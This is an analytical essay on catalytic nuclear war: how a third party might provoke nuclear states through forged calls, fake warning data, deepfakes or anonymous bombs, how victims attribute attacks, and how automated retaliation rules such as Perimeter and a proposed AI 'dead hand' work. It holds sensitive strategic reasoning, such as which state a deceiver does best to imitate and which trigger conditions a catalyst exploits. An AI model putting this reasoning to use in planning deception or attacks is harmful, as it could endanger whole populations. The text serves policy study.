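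A forged threat also has an advantage over an anonymous explosion because the caller tells the victim whom to blame, so the deception supplies the third link as well as the second. But a threat gives the victim much less reason to fire than an explosion does, and Pakistan prepared to defend itself rather than attack.

Even an alert that stops short of war could be useful to a terrorist group. Captain Bill McQuilkin, who ran a Pentagon team during the crisis, wondered whether terrorists might be trying to make Pakistan deploy its nuclear weapons in order to seize them. A group that seized one would have the means to carry out a real attack.

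### The false report of 2016

A much cruder deception, a fake news article about an Israeli threat, fooled Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif. Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016) points out that the article's headline attributed the threat to Israel's defence minister, while its first paragraph attributed it to a former minister, Moshe Ya'alon. Anyone who read past the headline could have noticed the contradiction, but Asif responded with a reminder of Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

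NTI's *Fake News, Real Consequences* reports that Asif later deleted the tweet. The mistake was easy to undo partly because he made it in public, where Israel could see it at once and correct it. In 2008, by contrast, India learned only from third countries that Zardari thought he had received a threat from Mukherjee. It also helped that Pakistan and Israel were not in a crisis and neither had reason to expect an attack from the other.

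### False data in warning systems

Planting a false attack in a warning system is much harder than making a telephone call, but it would leave the victim far less time to discover the truth. A catalyst would need access to a closed military network and detailed knowledge of what a real attack looks like on it. It would then have to keep the deception consistent, because satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine and radars detect the missile itself, and both should report the same attack in the right place and order.

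Officials would also look for evidence from outside the warning system. Erin Dumbacher writes in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025) that American officials might check recent statements by foreign leaders, social media, foreign news, and satellite data for activity at known military sites. A large surprise attack should leave traces in some of these sources, so finding none would give a cautious official a reason to doubt the warning, though it wouldn't prove the warning false.

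The standard reply to fears of hacked warning systems is that these systems are separated from other networks and from each other, so that one can expose an error in another. How much protection this gives depends on whether they are truly independent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an intruder could make either of two warning systems report a false attack with probability 0.1. If the systems share nothing, the chance of deceiving both is

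0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

Now suppose that both also pass their data through one piece of software, which the intruder could corrupt with probability 0.05. The chance of a false report from both becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.06.

The shared software makes the deception about six times as likely, even though it is harder to corrupt than either system on its own.

This is a good reason to worry about plans to combine warning data with AI. Dumbacher opposes such plans mainly because the software could make mistakes. There have been no nuclear attacks since 1945, so engineers would have to train it on missile tests, space tracking and synthetic data. She also cites research in which people with average knowledge of AI tended to defer to its output rather than check it. A catalyst that fooled the software would probably also fool an official who deferred to it.

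Nobody outside government can say how independent the real systems are. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* reports that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, and that a very large number of non-nuclear networks and sensors feed, or could feed, into nuclear ones. Having so many systems makes it harder to forge a complete picture of an attack. But every connection to a non-nuclear network is also a possible way in, and with so many connections it must be difficult to know which systems depend on the same source.

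### Johnson's argument about AI

Johnson argued in 2021 that a group might now find it easier to provoke a nuclear war than to obtain a nuclear weapon, and his argument depends on deceptions like these. In his summary for the Modern War Institute, he concedes that an attack on early-warning satellites and radars would probably be beyond opportunistic and less sophisticated groups. But he expects AI and autonomous systems to lower the skill required, especially for groups that manipulate information rather than break into the warning systems themselves.

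He illustrates this with three fictional scenarios. In the first, a non-state group carries out a cyber operation against two rival states, and each traces it to the other. One of them believes an attack is coming and strikes first. In the second, a third party waits for a period of tension and floods social media and public mapping sites with false satellite images and location data that seem to show one state moving its mobile nuclear missiles. The state's rival cannot tell whether the material is real, so it attacks. In the third, a state hires hackers to make a deepfake, a convincing AI-generated forgery of video or sound. The video shows a rival's commanders plotting a surprise attack, and the hackers leak it into the intended victim's intelligence systems.

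Johnson calls deceiving both sides at once a "double-sided catalytic attack". A catalyst needs to fool only one government, but if it fools both, each takes the other's denial for a lie. Fooling both also makes a launch more likely, because either government might fire. If each has an assumed 0.1 probability of firing, independently of the other, the probability that at least one fires is 1 − 0.9², or 0.19.

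The two decisions would hardly be independent. A deceived government puts its forces on alert, and its rival then sees real aircraft and missile launchers moving, which the catalyst doesn't have to forge. In 2008, Indian radar operators could have seen genuine armed Pakistani patrols without knowing about the call that caused them. But deceiving both sides gives two intelligence services a chance to find the forgery, and the deception fails if either can prove it to the other.

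The decision to fire is the weak point of all three scenarios. In each, a government starts a war on evidence it could not confirm, a step Schelling thought the novelists had made too easy. Johnson's explanation is that people under pressure rely on quick, intuitive judgments and see what they expect to see. He argues that their existing beliefs affect whether they accept a forgery more than their gullibility does. Pakistan's reaction in 2008 supports him up to a point, since its leaders already had reason to expect Indian retaliation. But they responded with an alert rather than an attack, which gave others time to discover the truth.

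Johnson (2023) acknowledges that his arguments in a later article, *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, are "mostly deductive" because there is so little evidence about how nuclear crises escalate. The scenarios are mostly deductive for the same reason. They show how a catalytic war might begin, but not how likely one is.

### Deepfakes

Dumbacher argues that a deepfake could convince the leader of a nuclear state that a first strike was under way. It might also lead an American president to mistake Russian missile tests for the start of an offensive, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an attack on an ally. The danger is greater because American law lets the president order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone, so a false belief held by one person for a few minutes could be enough to cause a launch.

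Her examples of actual deepfakes are less alarming. A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a widely seen video appeared to show President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. In 2023, another deepfake persuaded some people that Vladimir Putin had interrupted state television to announce a full mobilisation. Ukraine went on fighting, and neither video led a government to take a military step. They are good evidence that deepfakes can mislead the public, but much weaker evidence that they can mislead a government with its own sources of information.

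The best evidence that leaders can be deceived comes from the 2008 and 2016 cases, which involved no AI, only a man with a mobile phone in 2008 and a badly written website in 2016. This makes Dumbacher's fear more plausible, but it also suggests that the quality of the forgery was not the main obstacle for hoaxers. Even a perfect imitation of Mukherjee's voice would have failed in Washington if the staff there had insisted on calling him back. *Pyrite or Panic?* (Wilde 2025) argues for institutional rather than digital safeguards against deepfakes, and the 2008 calls seem to support that argument.

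AI may matter more because it can produce many forgeries that agree with one another. A government that doubts a video will look for other evidence, and a catalyst could now supply false photographs, eyewitness reports and news stories to match. American officials consult social media and foreign news when they try to confirm a warning, so a well-prepared catalyst could fake some of the evidence they check as well as the original claim. Classified sources would be much harder to imitate, so a state with its own satellites has a considerable advantage over one that depends on public images. Johnson's scenario of false missile movements looks more dangerous for a state that depends on public images.

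### What tests of AI hacking can show

Johnson expects AI to reduce the skill an attacker needs, which researchers can partly test. The UK government's AI Security Institute examines how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, including on simulated networks.

If a model can carry out an entire intrusion in such a test, a small group may no longer need a team of expert hackers, which would support part of Johnson's argument. But a catalyst would have to obtain a capable model that did not refuse to help, and success against a simulated network would not show that the model could enter a nuclear warning system.

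Isolating a system from the internet would stop many intruders, but not all. Johnson notes that missile submarines, once thought impossible to hack, are exposed to malicious software during construction or maintenance in port. Isolated systems still need parts and updates from outside, so the most relevant kind of attack to test in a simulation is probably a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through a supplier it trusts.

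An intruder that got into an isolated network might be unable to see the results of its work or send new instructions, which would prevent the trial and error possible in an ordinary company's network. It would have to prepare a convincing false attack in advance, for equipment on which it could not practise, and have it appear during a crisis whose timing it could not schedule. A small group with a very capable AI model would face the same difficulties.

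Breaking a warning system is much easier than making it show a false attack, and a catalyst might settle for that. Johnson points out that a state that cannot determine an attacker's intent may conclude that the attack was meant to undermine its nuclear deterrent. If its warning screens went blank during a crisis, a government might think that its rival had blinded it before launching missiles. Blank screens would be less convincing than a display of approaching warheads, and the government could still wait to see whether anything landed. But unlike a forged attack, the sabotage would be real, and the government would have to work out who was responsible.

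## How a victim works out who attacked

Attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, can take anywhere from a minute to more than a year, depending mostly on how the attack was delivered. A catalyst who can choose the method will prefer one that leaves the victim unsure who attacked.

### Missiles, bombs and network intrusions

A missile fired from land is the easiest to trace, because early-warning satellites can detect which country it came from within about a minute of launch. The launch point doesn't show who gave the order, so a launch by a mutinous officer would look the same as one ordered by the government. But to exploit this, a third party would have to take over a launcher inside the rival's territory, which few outsiders could do.

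Satellites would detect a launch at sea just as quickly, but the launch point would not show which country had fired. The victim would have to combine the missile's type and flight path with whatever it knew about the positions of other countries' submarines. It might identify the attacker at once if its navy had been following the submarine, but otherwise it might need days. Hayes describes a similar problem, in which a submarine attacks an aircraft carrier group or important anti-submarine forces and the victim cannot tell whose submarine it was. The victim might then destroy every submarine that threatened its nuclear forces, and so attack two countries when only one was guilty.

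After a smuggled bomb exploded, investigators would rely partly on nuclear forensics, the analysis of nuclear material or bomb debris for clues to its origin. The proportions of different isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses) reflect the reactor or enrichment plant that made the material. Laboratories might have first results within days, but comparing them with records of each country's material could take weeks or months. The National Academies committee expects American forensics to identify likely sources or rule them out, which falls short of identifying the attacker.

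Even a perfect forensic match would show only where the nuclear material came from. Investigators might trace a bomb's material to a Russian plant without learning whether the Russian government had supplied it or thieves had stolen it twenty years earlier. Litwak (2016), in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, counts nine states from which a group could obtain a weapon and 26 with weapons-grade material in their civilian stocks.

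Network intrusions are often the hardest attacks to trace, because an intruder can work through computers in other countries and copy another group's tools. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes several cases in which the victim was slow to identify the attacker or blamed the wrong one. In one case, in 1998, intruders took sensitive data from American military networks while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi, and the Department of Defense at first blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. They weren't trying to frame anyone, but the Americans already expected trouble from Iraq and interpreted the evidence accordingly.

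According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. The Washington Post reported the deception about two weeks later. Iran took far longer to work out why its centrifuges at Natanz were failing. For more than a year it blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic sabotage, until European researchers discovered Stuxnet, the computer worm responsible.

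The times in the following table are rough orders of magnitude.

| Attack | What the first evidence shows | Time to a reasonably confident answer |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile | Country of launch | Minutes |
| Missile from a submarine | A point in the ocean | Minutes if someone was tracking the submarine, otherwise days or longer |
| Smuggled bomb | That a bomb exploded | Days to months |
| Network intrusion | Often a computer in an uninvolved country | Days to more than a year |

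A missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take ten minutes or less. Officers need part of that time to confirm the launch and reach the president, so under launch on warning a president might have about ten minutes to decide in the first case and almost none in the second. The only evidence of who attacked that arrives in time is the satellite's report of a launch point.

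This comparison overstates the problem for a smuggled bomb. Once the bomb has exploded, no missiles are in flight, so the government need not fire within minutes unless it expects a second attack to destroy its leaders or weapons. The shortage of time matters most for a submarine launch and a forged warning. Investigators might need months to trace the intruder behind a forged warning, but waiting half an hour would show that the warning was false.

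### What one explosion says about the culprit

Before the laboratories report, a government can learn something about the attacker by asking who would attack in this way. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much difference this can make. The numbers here are assumed.

Suppose that in a crisis a government thinks its rival is 90 per cent likely to be behind any attack and a third party 10 per cent. If the rival attacked, it would use a single bomb only 1 per cent of the time, because it would want to destroy the victim's forces before they could reply. A third party would use a single bomb 90 per cent of the time, since it probably has only one. After one explosion, the rival's share of suspicion is

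(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.009 / 0.099 ≈ 9 per cent.

The rival was by far the most likely suspect before the explosion, but the explosion has made it an unlikely one. An automated system with a preset target would still fire at the rival, just as it would if the rival were certainly guilty.

The result depends heavily on how likely the rival would be to open with a single bomb. If it would do so in 10 per cent of its attacks, perhaps to kill the leadership, its share of suspicion rises to 50 per cent. If it would do so in half of its attacks, its share rises to 83 per cent. A catalyst could therefore keep suspicion on the rival by imitating the rival's likely opening attack, but this would usually require more bombs, better targets or a convincing forgery of a large missile launch.

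The correction also depends on the government having thought of a third party beforehand. If it had given a third party only a 1 per cent chance, the probability that the rival attacked would still be 52 per cent after the explosion. If it had given a third party no chance at all, no evidence of this sort could change its mind. Officials who have at least heard of catalytic war are therefore better placed to resist one, although frightened people are unlikely to do the arithmetic correctly.

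### Hiding behind the usual suspect

The calculation treats the suspects' behaviour as fixed, but a potential attacker may be more willing to strike if it expects somebody else to get the blame. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky built their model to study this effect. They had cyberattacks in mind, but much of the reasoning applies to any attack of uncertain origin.

The model has one defender and several potential attackers, at most one of which gets an opportunity to attack. An attacker gains x from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender sees evidence that may be misleading. It gains y, which is less than 1, by retaliating against the culprit, but if it hits an innocent party it pays an extra cost of 1 and so comes out behind. Let aᵢ be the probability, before any evidence arrives, that suspect i attacks, and mᵢ the probability that the evidence would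 appear if i had attacked. Let a₀ and m₀ be the same quantities for the case where nobody attacks. The defender's belief that i is guilty is then

aᵢmᵢ / (a₀m₀ + a₁m₁ + … + aₙmₙ).

The single-bomb example used this formula with two suspects and no possibility of a false alarm. The defender retaliates against a suspect when its belief in that suspect's guilt exceeds 1 − y. A potential attacker strikes when attacking raises its own chance of suffering retaliation by less than x.

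If one suspect becomes more aggressive, any given piece of evidence points more strongly to it and less strongly to everyone else. The others then face less retaliation when they attack, so they attack more often too. For example, suppose the defender must be 75 per cent sure who attacked before it retaliates. Suspects A and B attack equally often, and a certain clue appears after 20 per cent of A's attacks and 80 per cent of B's. A defender that finds the clue is 80 per cent sure that B is guilty and retaliates. If A starts attacking three times as often, the same clue makes the defender only 57 per cent sure that B is guilty, so it does not retaliate against B.

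This states more precisely Kahn's remark that an obvious suspect makes an attack safer for a third power. It also means that a nuclear power cannot judge its rival's threats and provocations only by their effect on the two of them, because such behavior also makes it easier for everyone else to attack without being blamed. The process doesn't escalate without limit, since how well each suspect is hidden depends on how aggressive it is relative to the others. If all of them attacked twice as often, none would be better hidden than before.

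### When better detection backfires

Better detection does not always strengthen deterrence. Baliga and colleagues give an example in which Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia. It is equally likely that Israel has an opportunity to attack, that Saudi Arabia does, or that neither does. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked.

At first Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. The Israeli attacks it detects always look Israeli, while the Saudi attacks it detects look Israeli half the time and Saudi the other half. In equilibrium, Israel takes 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50 per cent. An attack that looks Israeli therefore has a 76 per cent chance of being Israeli, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate.

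Iran now learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones that it used to miss look Saudi. Deterrence then unravels in four steps.

1. An attack that looks Saudi is now Saudi with probability only 38 per cent, so Iran stops retaliating for such attacks.
2. Saudi Arabia has nothing left to fear and takes every opportunity.
3. With more Saudi attacks around, one that looks Israeli is Israeli with probability only 62 per cent, so Iran stops retaliating for those too.
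4. Israel also takes every opportunity.

Iran's improved sensors raise the chance of an attack on it from 43 to 67 per cent. The harm comes from attacks that Iran detects but blames on the wrong attacker. Reducing false alarms always helps. Detecting more attacks always helps if Iran can identify who launched the newly detected ones.

In a second example, discovering a new clue leads to more attacks. Suppose the United States discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, but that appears in just a quarter of its attacks. When an attack seems to come from North Korean servers and the snippet is missing, American officials now have more reason to suspect a false alarm. In the paper's numerical example, the chance of retaliation after such evidence falls from two-thirds to one-third, and North Korea attacks a third of the time instead of a quarter.

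If nuclear forensics laboratories could recognise most of a country's plutonium, bomb debris that didn't match would suggest that the country was not the attacker. This would protect an innocent country from a catalyst that used a bomb made elsewhere, but it would also help a guilty country that had obtained unfamiliar material.

The model also suggests that, other things being equal, a deceiver does best to imitate a state that is aggressive, easy to detect and easy to identify. The last two traits help because the evidence nearly always points to such a state when it does attack, which makes evidence against it especially damning. Two nuclear rivals that watch each other constantly and know each other's weapons well fit this description closely.

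### Retaliating on clear evidence

Baliga and colleagues then consider a defender that can commit in advance to a retaliation policy. Such a defender should retaliate more than it otherwise would after some but not all kinds of evidence, and every potential attacker will then attack less. In one of their examples, commitment raises the chance of retaliation after strong evidence from a half to three-quarters and cuts it after ambiguous evidence from a half to zero. The cut follows because the higher chance of retaliation after strong evidence deters so many real attacks that an ambiguous signal is now more likely to be a false alarm.

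The extra retaliation works best against suspects whose attacks are easy to identify or who are nearly indifferent between attacking and not attacking, so it should not fall mainly on the most aggressive suspect. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky warn that if the United States concentrates on China and Russia and hits back hard after every cyberattack, it tempts other adversaries to attack and risks punishing the wrong party.

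For catalytic war, the model leaves out something essential. Its attackers like to see the blame fall elsewhere only because they then escape punishment themselves. A catalyst also wants the defender to hit the rival. If it values that outcome at v, it attacks when

x + v × (rise in the rival's chance of being hit) > (rise in its own chance of being hit).

The scheme is again more attractive when the victim is readier to retaliate, provided that the evidence points to the rival. The case for holding fire when the evidence is ambiguous is therefore even stronger than in the original model.

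The model also covers only the first round of retaliation. The economists suggest that in a cyber conflict, confusion about who attacked might even keep the fighting from spreading, because a state punished by mistake might not know whom to hit back. But a nuclear power struck by land-based missiles would know where they came from.

### A terrorist explosion during a crisis

Hayes considers attribution after a terrorist nuclear attack in Northeast Asia. He doubts that the explosion alone would start a nuclear war, but he expects it to matter when states are already close to war, with their forces on alert and their leaders under strain.

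His account is based on the always-never criteria. In a crisis, states shift their emphasis from preventing unauthorised use ("never") to making sure the weapons will work when ordered ("always"). A terrorist explosion could push several states further in that direction at once. Each would see the others preparing and might read this as a sign of guilt or of an imminent attack.

Blame would depend partly on who carried out the attack. If an insider at a nuclear facility did it, investigators might identify the person quickly and learn whether a foreign state was involved. If outsiders did it, the suspicion matrix would apply, and the attackers could make matters worse by falsely claiming a state sponsor. Hayes notes that Japan, China and South Korea have made much progress in nuclear forensics, but he isn't confident that they could identify the culprit if a sponsor had tried to hide its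 role.

Robert Ayson reached a similar conclusion in *After a Terrorist Nuclear Attack* (2010), which Hayes quotes. Ayson thought it "just possible" that a terrorist attack, especially a nuclear one, could start a chain of events leading to a massive nuclear exchange between states. He argued that leaders should worry as much about their own response as about the attack, and plan how to control themselves as well as how to keep bombs from terrorists.

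Ayson and Hayes argue that this could happen, but neither claims to know how likely it is. Hayes concedes that the shock might instead lead rival states to stand down and hunt the terrorists together, though he thinks this far less likely, a judgment he calls intuitive. The Bayesian example suggests that governments may have better reasons for restraint than he allows. But if the rivals' forces were already exchanging fire, a nuclear attack by one of them would seem much more plausible.

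### Would investigators find the sponsor?

Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, are much more confident about attribution. They argue that a state could not give a bomb to a terrorist group and stay anonymous, so it would be as reluctant to do this as to use the bomb directly. They found that investigators had identified the culprits in 97 per cent of terrorist attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally. The Belfer Center's policy brief on the same research, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, gives a figure of 73 per cent for high-casualty attacks in general.

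According to the brief, nuclear forensics would play only a small part in identifying the attacker. Investigators usually identify the group behind an attack through telephone intercepts, computer surveillance, informants and tips from allies, and they would work harder after a nuclear attack than after any other. Once they knew the group, its sponsor would be easy to identify, because a state would give a bomb only to a group it had worked with for years, and most groups have only one or two sponsors. Pakistan, for example, would not risk its survival by giving a bomb to Hezbollah, which Iran sponsors, and Iran would not take that risk with Lashkar-e-Taiba.

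This is good evidence that a state sponsor would run a grave risk of exposure, but weaker evidence that the victim would identify a catalyst in time. The percentages count attacks that investigators eventually solved, and a catalyst needs to stay hidden only until the victim fires. The attacks were also conventional, and many groups are happy to claim responsibility for such attacks, whereas a catalyst would do all it could to implicate someone else. Ordinary intelligence can also mislead. Litwak recounts that in 2009 the CIA intercepted a conversation suggesting that the Pakistani Taliban had obtained nuclear devices. The report alarmed the whole American policy-making community before it proved unfounded.

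Lieber and Press also argue that a victim would not need proof before retaliating. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*, they ask whether lingering doubts would really keep Israel from retaliating harshly against Tehran if Hezbollah bombed Israel and Israel suspected Iran of supplying the weapon. This is persuasive as a warning to Iran, but it would encourage a third party that wanted a war between Israel and Iran, because that party would only need to make Israel suspect Iran.

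American policy is less definite. Since 2006, Washington has said it would hold a state "fully accountable" for helping terrorists acquire or use nuclear weapons. Litwak points out that the phrase is deliberately vague and does not commit the United States to strike the country that the bomb came from. If the United States firmly promised to do so, a catalyst would know to steal material from the country it wanted the United States to attack.

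### Nine nuclear states

In much of the early debate, the victim had one serious rival. There are now nine nuclear-armed states, so each has eight possible nuclear attackers, and a catalyst might try to set any of 36 pairs against each other. Specialists disagree about how far a victim could narrow the list. The Belfer Center brief argued in 2013 that Pakistan was the only country sponsoring terrorism that had a nuclear weapon or enough material to make one. Litwak's main suspects after a nuclear explosion in a city were Pakistan, Russia and North Korea, partly because he considered theft and sale as well as deliberate sponsorship.

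More suspects could make a government less likely to retaliate against the wrong one. Suppose the single-bomb example included the seven other nuclear states instead of one third party. Each has a 2 per cent chance of being behind an attack, which leaves 86 per cent for the rival, and each would use a single bomb 90 per cent of the time. After one explosion, the rival's share of suspicion falls to about 6 per cent, but each other state's share is only about 13 per cent. The government would have good reason to think its rival innocent but no idea who was guilty, so it would be sensible to fire at nobody and keep investigating. The confusion that the guilty state was relying on would then prevent the war it wanted.

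States other than the victim also have to interpret events. Hayes ranks the nine nuclear-armed states in four tiers: the United States first, Russia and China second, France and Britain third, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea fourth. He observes that they share few rules about how to behave in a crisis. If the United States fired land-based missiles at North Korea, their shortest path would cross Russia, and Russian officers would have minutes to decide where the missiles were going.

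The nine nuclear-armed states also differ greatly in their ability to detect missile launches. The United States and Russia have satellites that do this, and China has been building its own. Pakistan isn't known to have any. If an explosion of unknown origin destroyed a Pakistani city during a crisis with India, Pakistan might have to rely on the United States or China to tell it whether India had launched a missile, and then decide whether to believe them.

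## How an automated retaliation system decides, and what outsiders can learn of its rule

A government that doubts who attacked it can wait for better evidence, but only while somebody with authority is still alive. Blair (2014), a former American missile launch officer and leading scholar of nuclear command, describes declassified American studies that all concluded a few Soviet weapons could kill American leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. Successive presidents gave some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. Soviet leaders would not delegate this authority, because their political system kept control at the top. They dug deep bunkers and built what Blair calls a "dead hand" apparatus that automated retaliation.

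### How Perimeter works

Most public knowledge of Perimeter comes from Blair, from the journalist David Hoffman, and from Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who helped build it. Nicholas Thompson (2009) interviewed Yarynich for Wired, and IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* quotes Yarynich's list of the tests the system applied. That list and Hoffman's account of the bunker together give the following sequence.

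1. A high official switches the system on in a crisis. At other times it lies semi-dormant.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors monitor Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion.
3. After an explosion, the system checks whether any communication link to the General Staff's war room still works. If one does, and between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, since officials who could order retaliation are presumably alive.
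4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to duty officers in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. If the officers decide to launch, command rockets fly across the country and broadcast the order to the surviving missiles.

Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, adds that the missiles could then launch even if their own crews were dead. The Soviets flew the command rocket seven times between 1979 and 1986, and six of the flights were fully successful. Perimeter entered service in January 1985.

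Perimeter was part of a wider Soviet procedure, which Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, describes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). In peacetime, Soviet missiles physically could not carry out a launch order. If early warning reported an attack, a duty officer would connect the political and military leaders in a conference call. They could then send a "preliminary command", which made it possible to transmit a launch order but did not launch anything. The leaders would decide whether to retaliate only after the General Staff had received confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. They might have dismissed a single explosion as an accident.

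The preliminary command also authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch itself, once it had confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post had been lost. The preliminary command looks like the activation step in Thompson's list, though the two accounts do not match exactly. Podvig thinks the threshold for sending it was not prohibitively high. A convincing false alarm might therefore have been enough to activate the system, but it could not have produced the nuclear explosions that the post had to confirm before ordering a launch.

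### Whether a human must still act

The accounts conflict most over the fourth and fifth steps. Some of the confusion goes back to interviews with former Soviet officials that BDM, a Pentagon contractor, used in a 1995 study. The study became public with the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). General Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, described a system that would launch all missiles automatically. Viktor Surikov, who had helped run a missile research institute, said the military leadership had rejected such a system on Korobushin's own advice. Vitaly Katayev, a senior defence adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, said the Dead Hand was definitely operational by the early 1980s but needed manual activation.

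Blair's descriptions also changed. In 1993, he described a system that would signal the rockets once its sensors detected an attack on Moscow and it lost its links to the commanders. By 2007, he was calling the retaliation "semi-automatic". Yarynich told Thompson that designers had produced several fully automatic systems before 1985 and that the high command had rejected them all. He stressed that with Perimeter, the people in the bunker "can" launch.

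In *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2006), Podvig went further and called Perimeter just a communication system, with no automatic response. By 2025 he was more cautious, writing that no outsider knows how much autonomy the reserve post's operators had, but that Soviet documents show the command system never operated in a fully automatic mode.

Even the number of officers in the bunker is uncertain. Hoffman and Beudot say three, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Thompson's article, refers to a single man.

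The evidence for a human decision is better than the evidence against it. Yarynich worked on the system, Hoffman's account agrees with his, and Podvig relies partly on documents from the time. But a human decision could still be close to automatic if the officers had standing orders to launch once the other conditions were met. No public source reproduces their orders.

### The rule as a conjunction

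On the most likely reading, Perimeter's trigger rule is a conjunction, meaning that every part of it must be true:

launch if the system is activated AND sensors detect nuclear explosions AND contact with the leadership is lost AND the officers consent.

Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND Corporation paper, represents a mistaken launch in much the same way. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the events that would have to cause it. Some conditions can come about in more than one way. The apparent explosion could be a terrorist bomb or a meteoroid, and contact could fail because of a cyberattack, a crime or a technical fault. A catalyst has a choice of methods wherever the tree has an OR, though each AND makes a launch less likely.

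| Condition | What a catalyst needs | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| System activated | A crisis grave enough for leaders to switch it on | They may do so in secret |
| Explosions detected | A nuclear bomb on Russian soil | Obtaining and delivering one |
| Contact lost | Every link to the leadership down at about the same time | There are several separate links |
| Officers consent | Officers who believe that the rival attacked | They may suspect somebody else |

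The first condition depends on leaders turning the system off again. Barrett points out that if they left it on, some risk of a mistaken launch would remain even without another crisis.

The explosion test protects very well against accidents, but much less well against somebody who has a bomb and can choose when and where to use it. According to Barrett, about eight asteroids a year explode in the atmosphere with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT. If they fall evenly over the Earth, one should explode within 50 kilometres of the centre of Moscow about once in 8,000 years. That explosion would matter only if Perimeter was on and the links had failed at the time.

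The conditions are also not independent of one another. A bomb in Vladivostok would leave the links to Moscow intact, so the system would shut down, but a bomb near the General Staff could supply both the explosion and the loss of contact. Suppose, with assumed numbers, that a catalyst explodes a bomb near Moscow during a crisis. The system is on with probability 0.5, the sensors register the blast with probability 0.9, every link fails with probability 0.4, and the officers consent with probability 0.1. The chance of a launch is

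0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.018.

If the bomb explodes in a distant city and the links fail with probability only 0.02, the chance falls to 0.0009.

Removing the officers from the rule raises the first figure tenfold, to 0.18. In general, dropping a condition that holds with probability r multiplies the chance of launch by 1/r. If the officers would consent nine times out of ten, removing them would raise the chance by only about 11 percent, which is why it matters so much whether they had standing orders.

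The officers are also the only part of the rule that can consider who attacked. The other three conditions establish that a nuclear weapon exploded and that the leaders are out of contact, which could be true whether the attacker was the United States, China or a terrorist group. Without the officers, the missiles would go to their preset targets, and the catalyst would complete the third link of its scheme without further effort.

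Barrett's fictional scenario shows how hard the officers' task could be. During a crisis between Russia and NATO, Russian leaders secretly activate the system. Heavy traffic and repeated cyberattacks make communications unreliable. Apocalyptic terrorists then explode a bomb near Washington and, two minutes later, another near Moscow. An official in the bunker feels the second blast, finds the links to headquarters dead, and has an hour in which he can launch. He doesn't know about the explosion near Washington, which would have been the best clue that a third party was attacking both countries.

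Barrett considers an attack by a third country particularly dangerous because such a country might well strike with explosives and disrupt communications at nearly the same time. He hopes the operators would keep this possibility in mind. The Bayesian example of the single bomb suggests they would have good reason to hesitate, provided their sensors could show that there had been only one or two explosions.

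### Rules that need only a warning

In 2019, two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed a system that might not need an explosion to trigger it. In an article that Air University republished, they argued that new weapons could leave the president too little time to respond. They quoted an engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might strike within six minutes of launch. Under their proposal, the president would choose responses in advance. AI would then detect an attack, decide which approved response fitted it, and direct the forces.

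They tentatively presented this as one of four options. The others were forces better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on good intelligence, and American weapons that would give adversaries equally little warning. They conceded that AI's failures are "numerous" and wrote that the choice among the options was not their main concern.

The 2019 article did not say exactly what evidence the system would require. Lowther and McGiffin were clearer five years later, in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. In manual mode, the system would only speed up the analysis of warning data and remind the president of the response he had preferred. In automatic mode, it would detect incoming weapons, match the attack to the closest of the president's chosen responses, and authorise it. Several different algorithms would have to agree on each assessment, and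 any disagreement would go to a human. The rule is roughly

launch if the system is in automatic mode AND the data show incoming weapons AND the algorithms agree.

For a catalyst, the most important difference from Perimeter is that a convincing forged warning would be enough, without any explosion and even if the president were alive and in contact. Forging one would still be very difficult. Lowther and McGiffin would keep the existing practice of checking satellite data against radar, and sending disagreements to a human would expose a clumsy forgery. But algorithms that all received the same false data might well agree.

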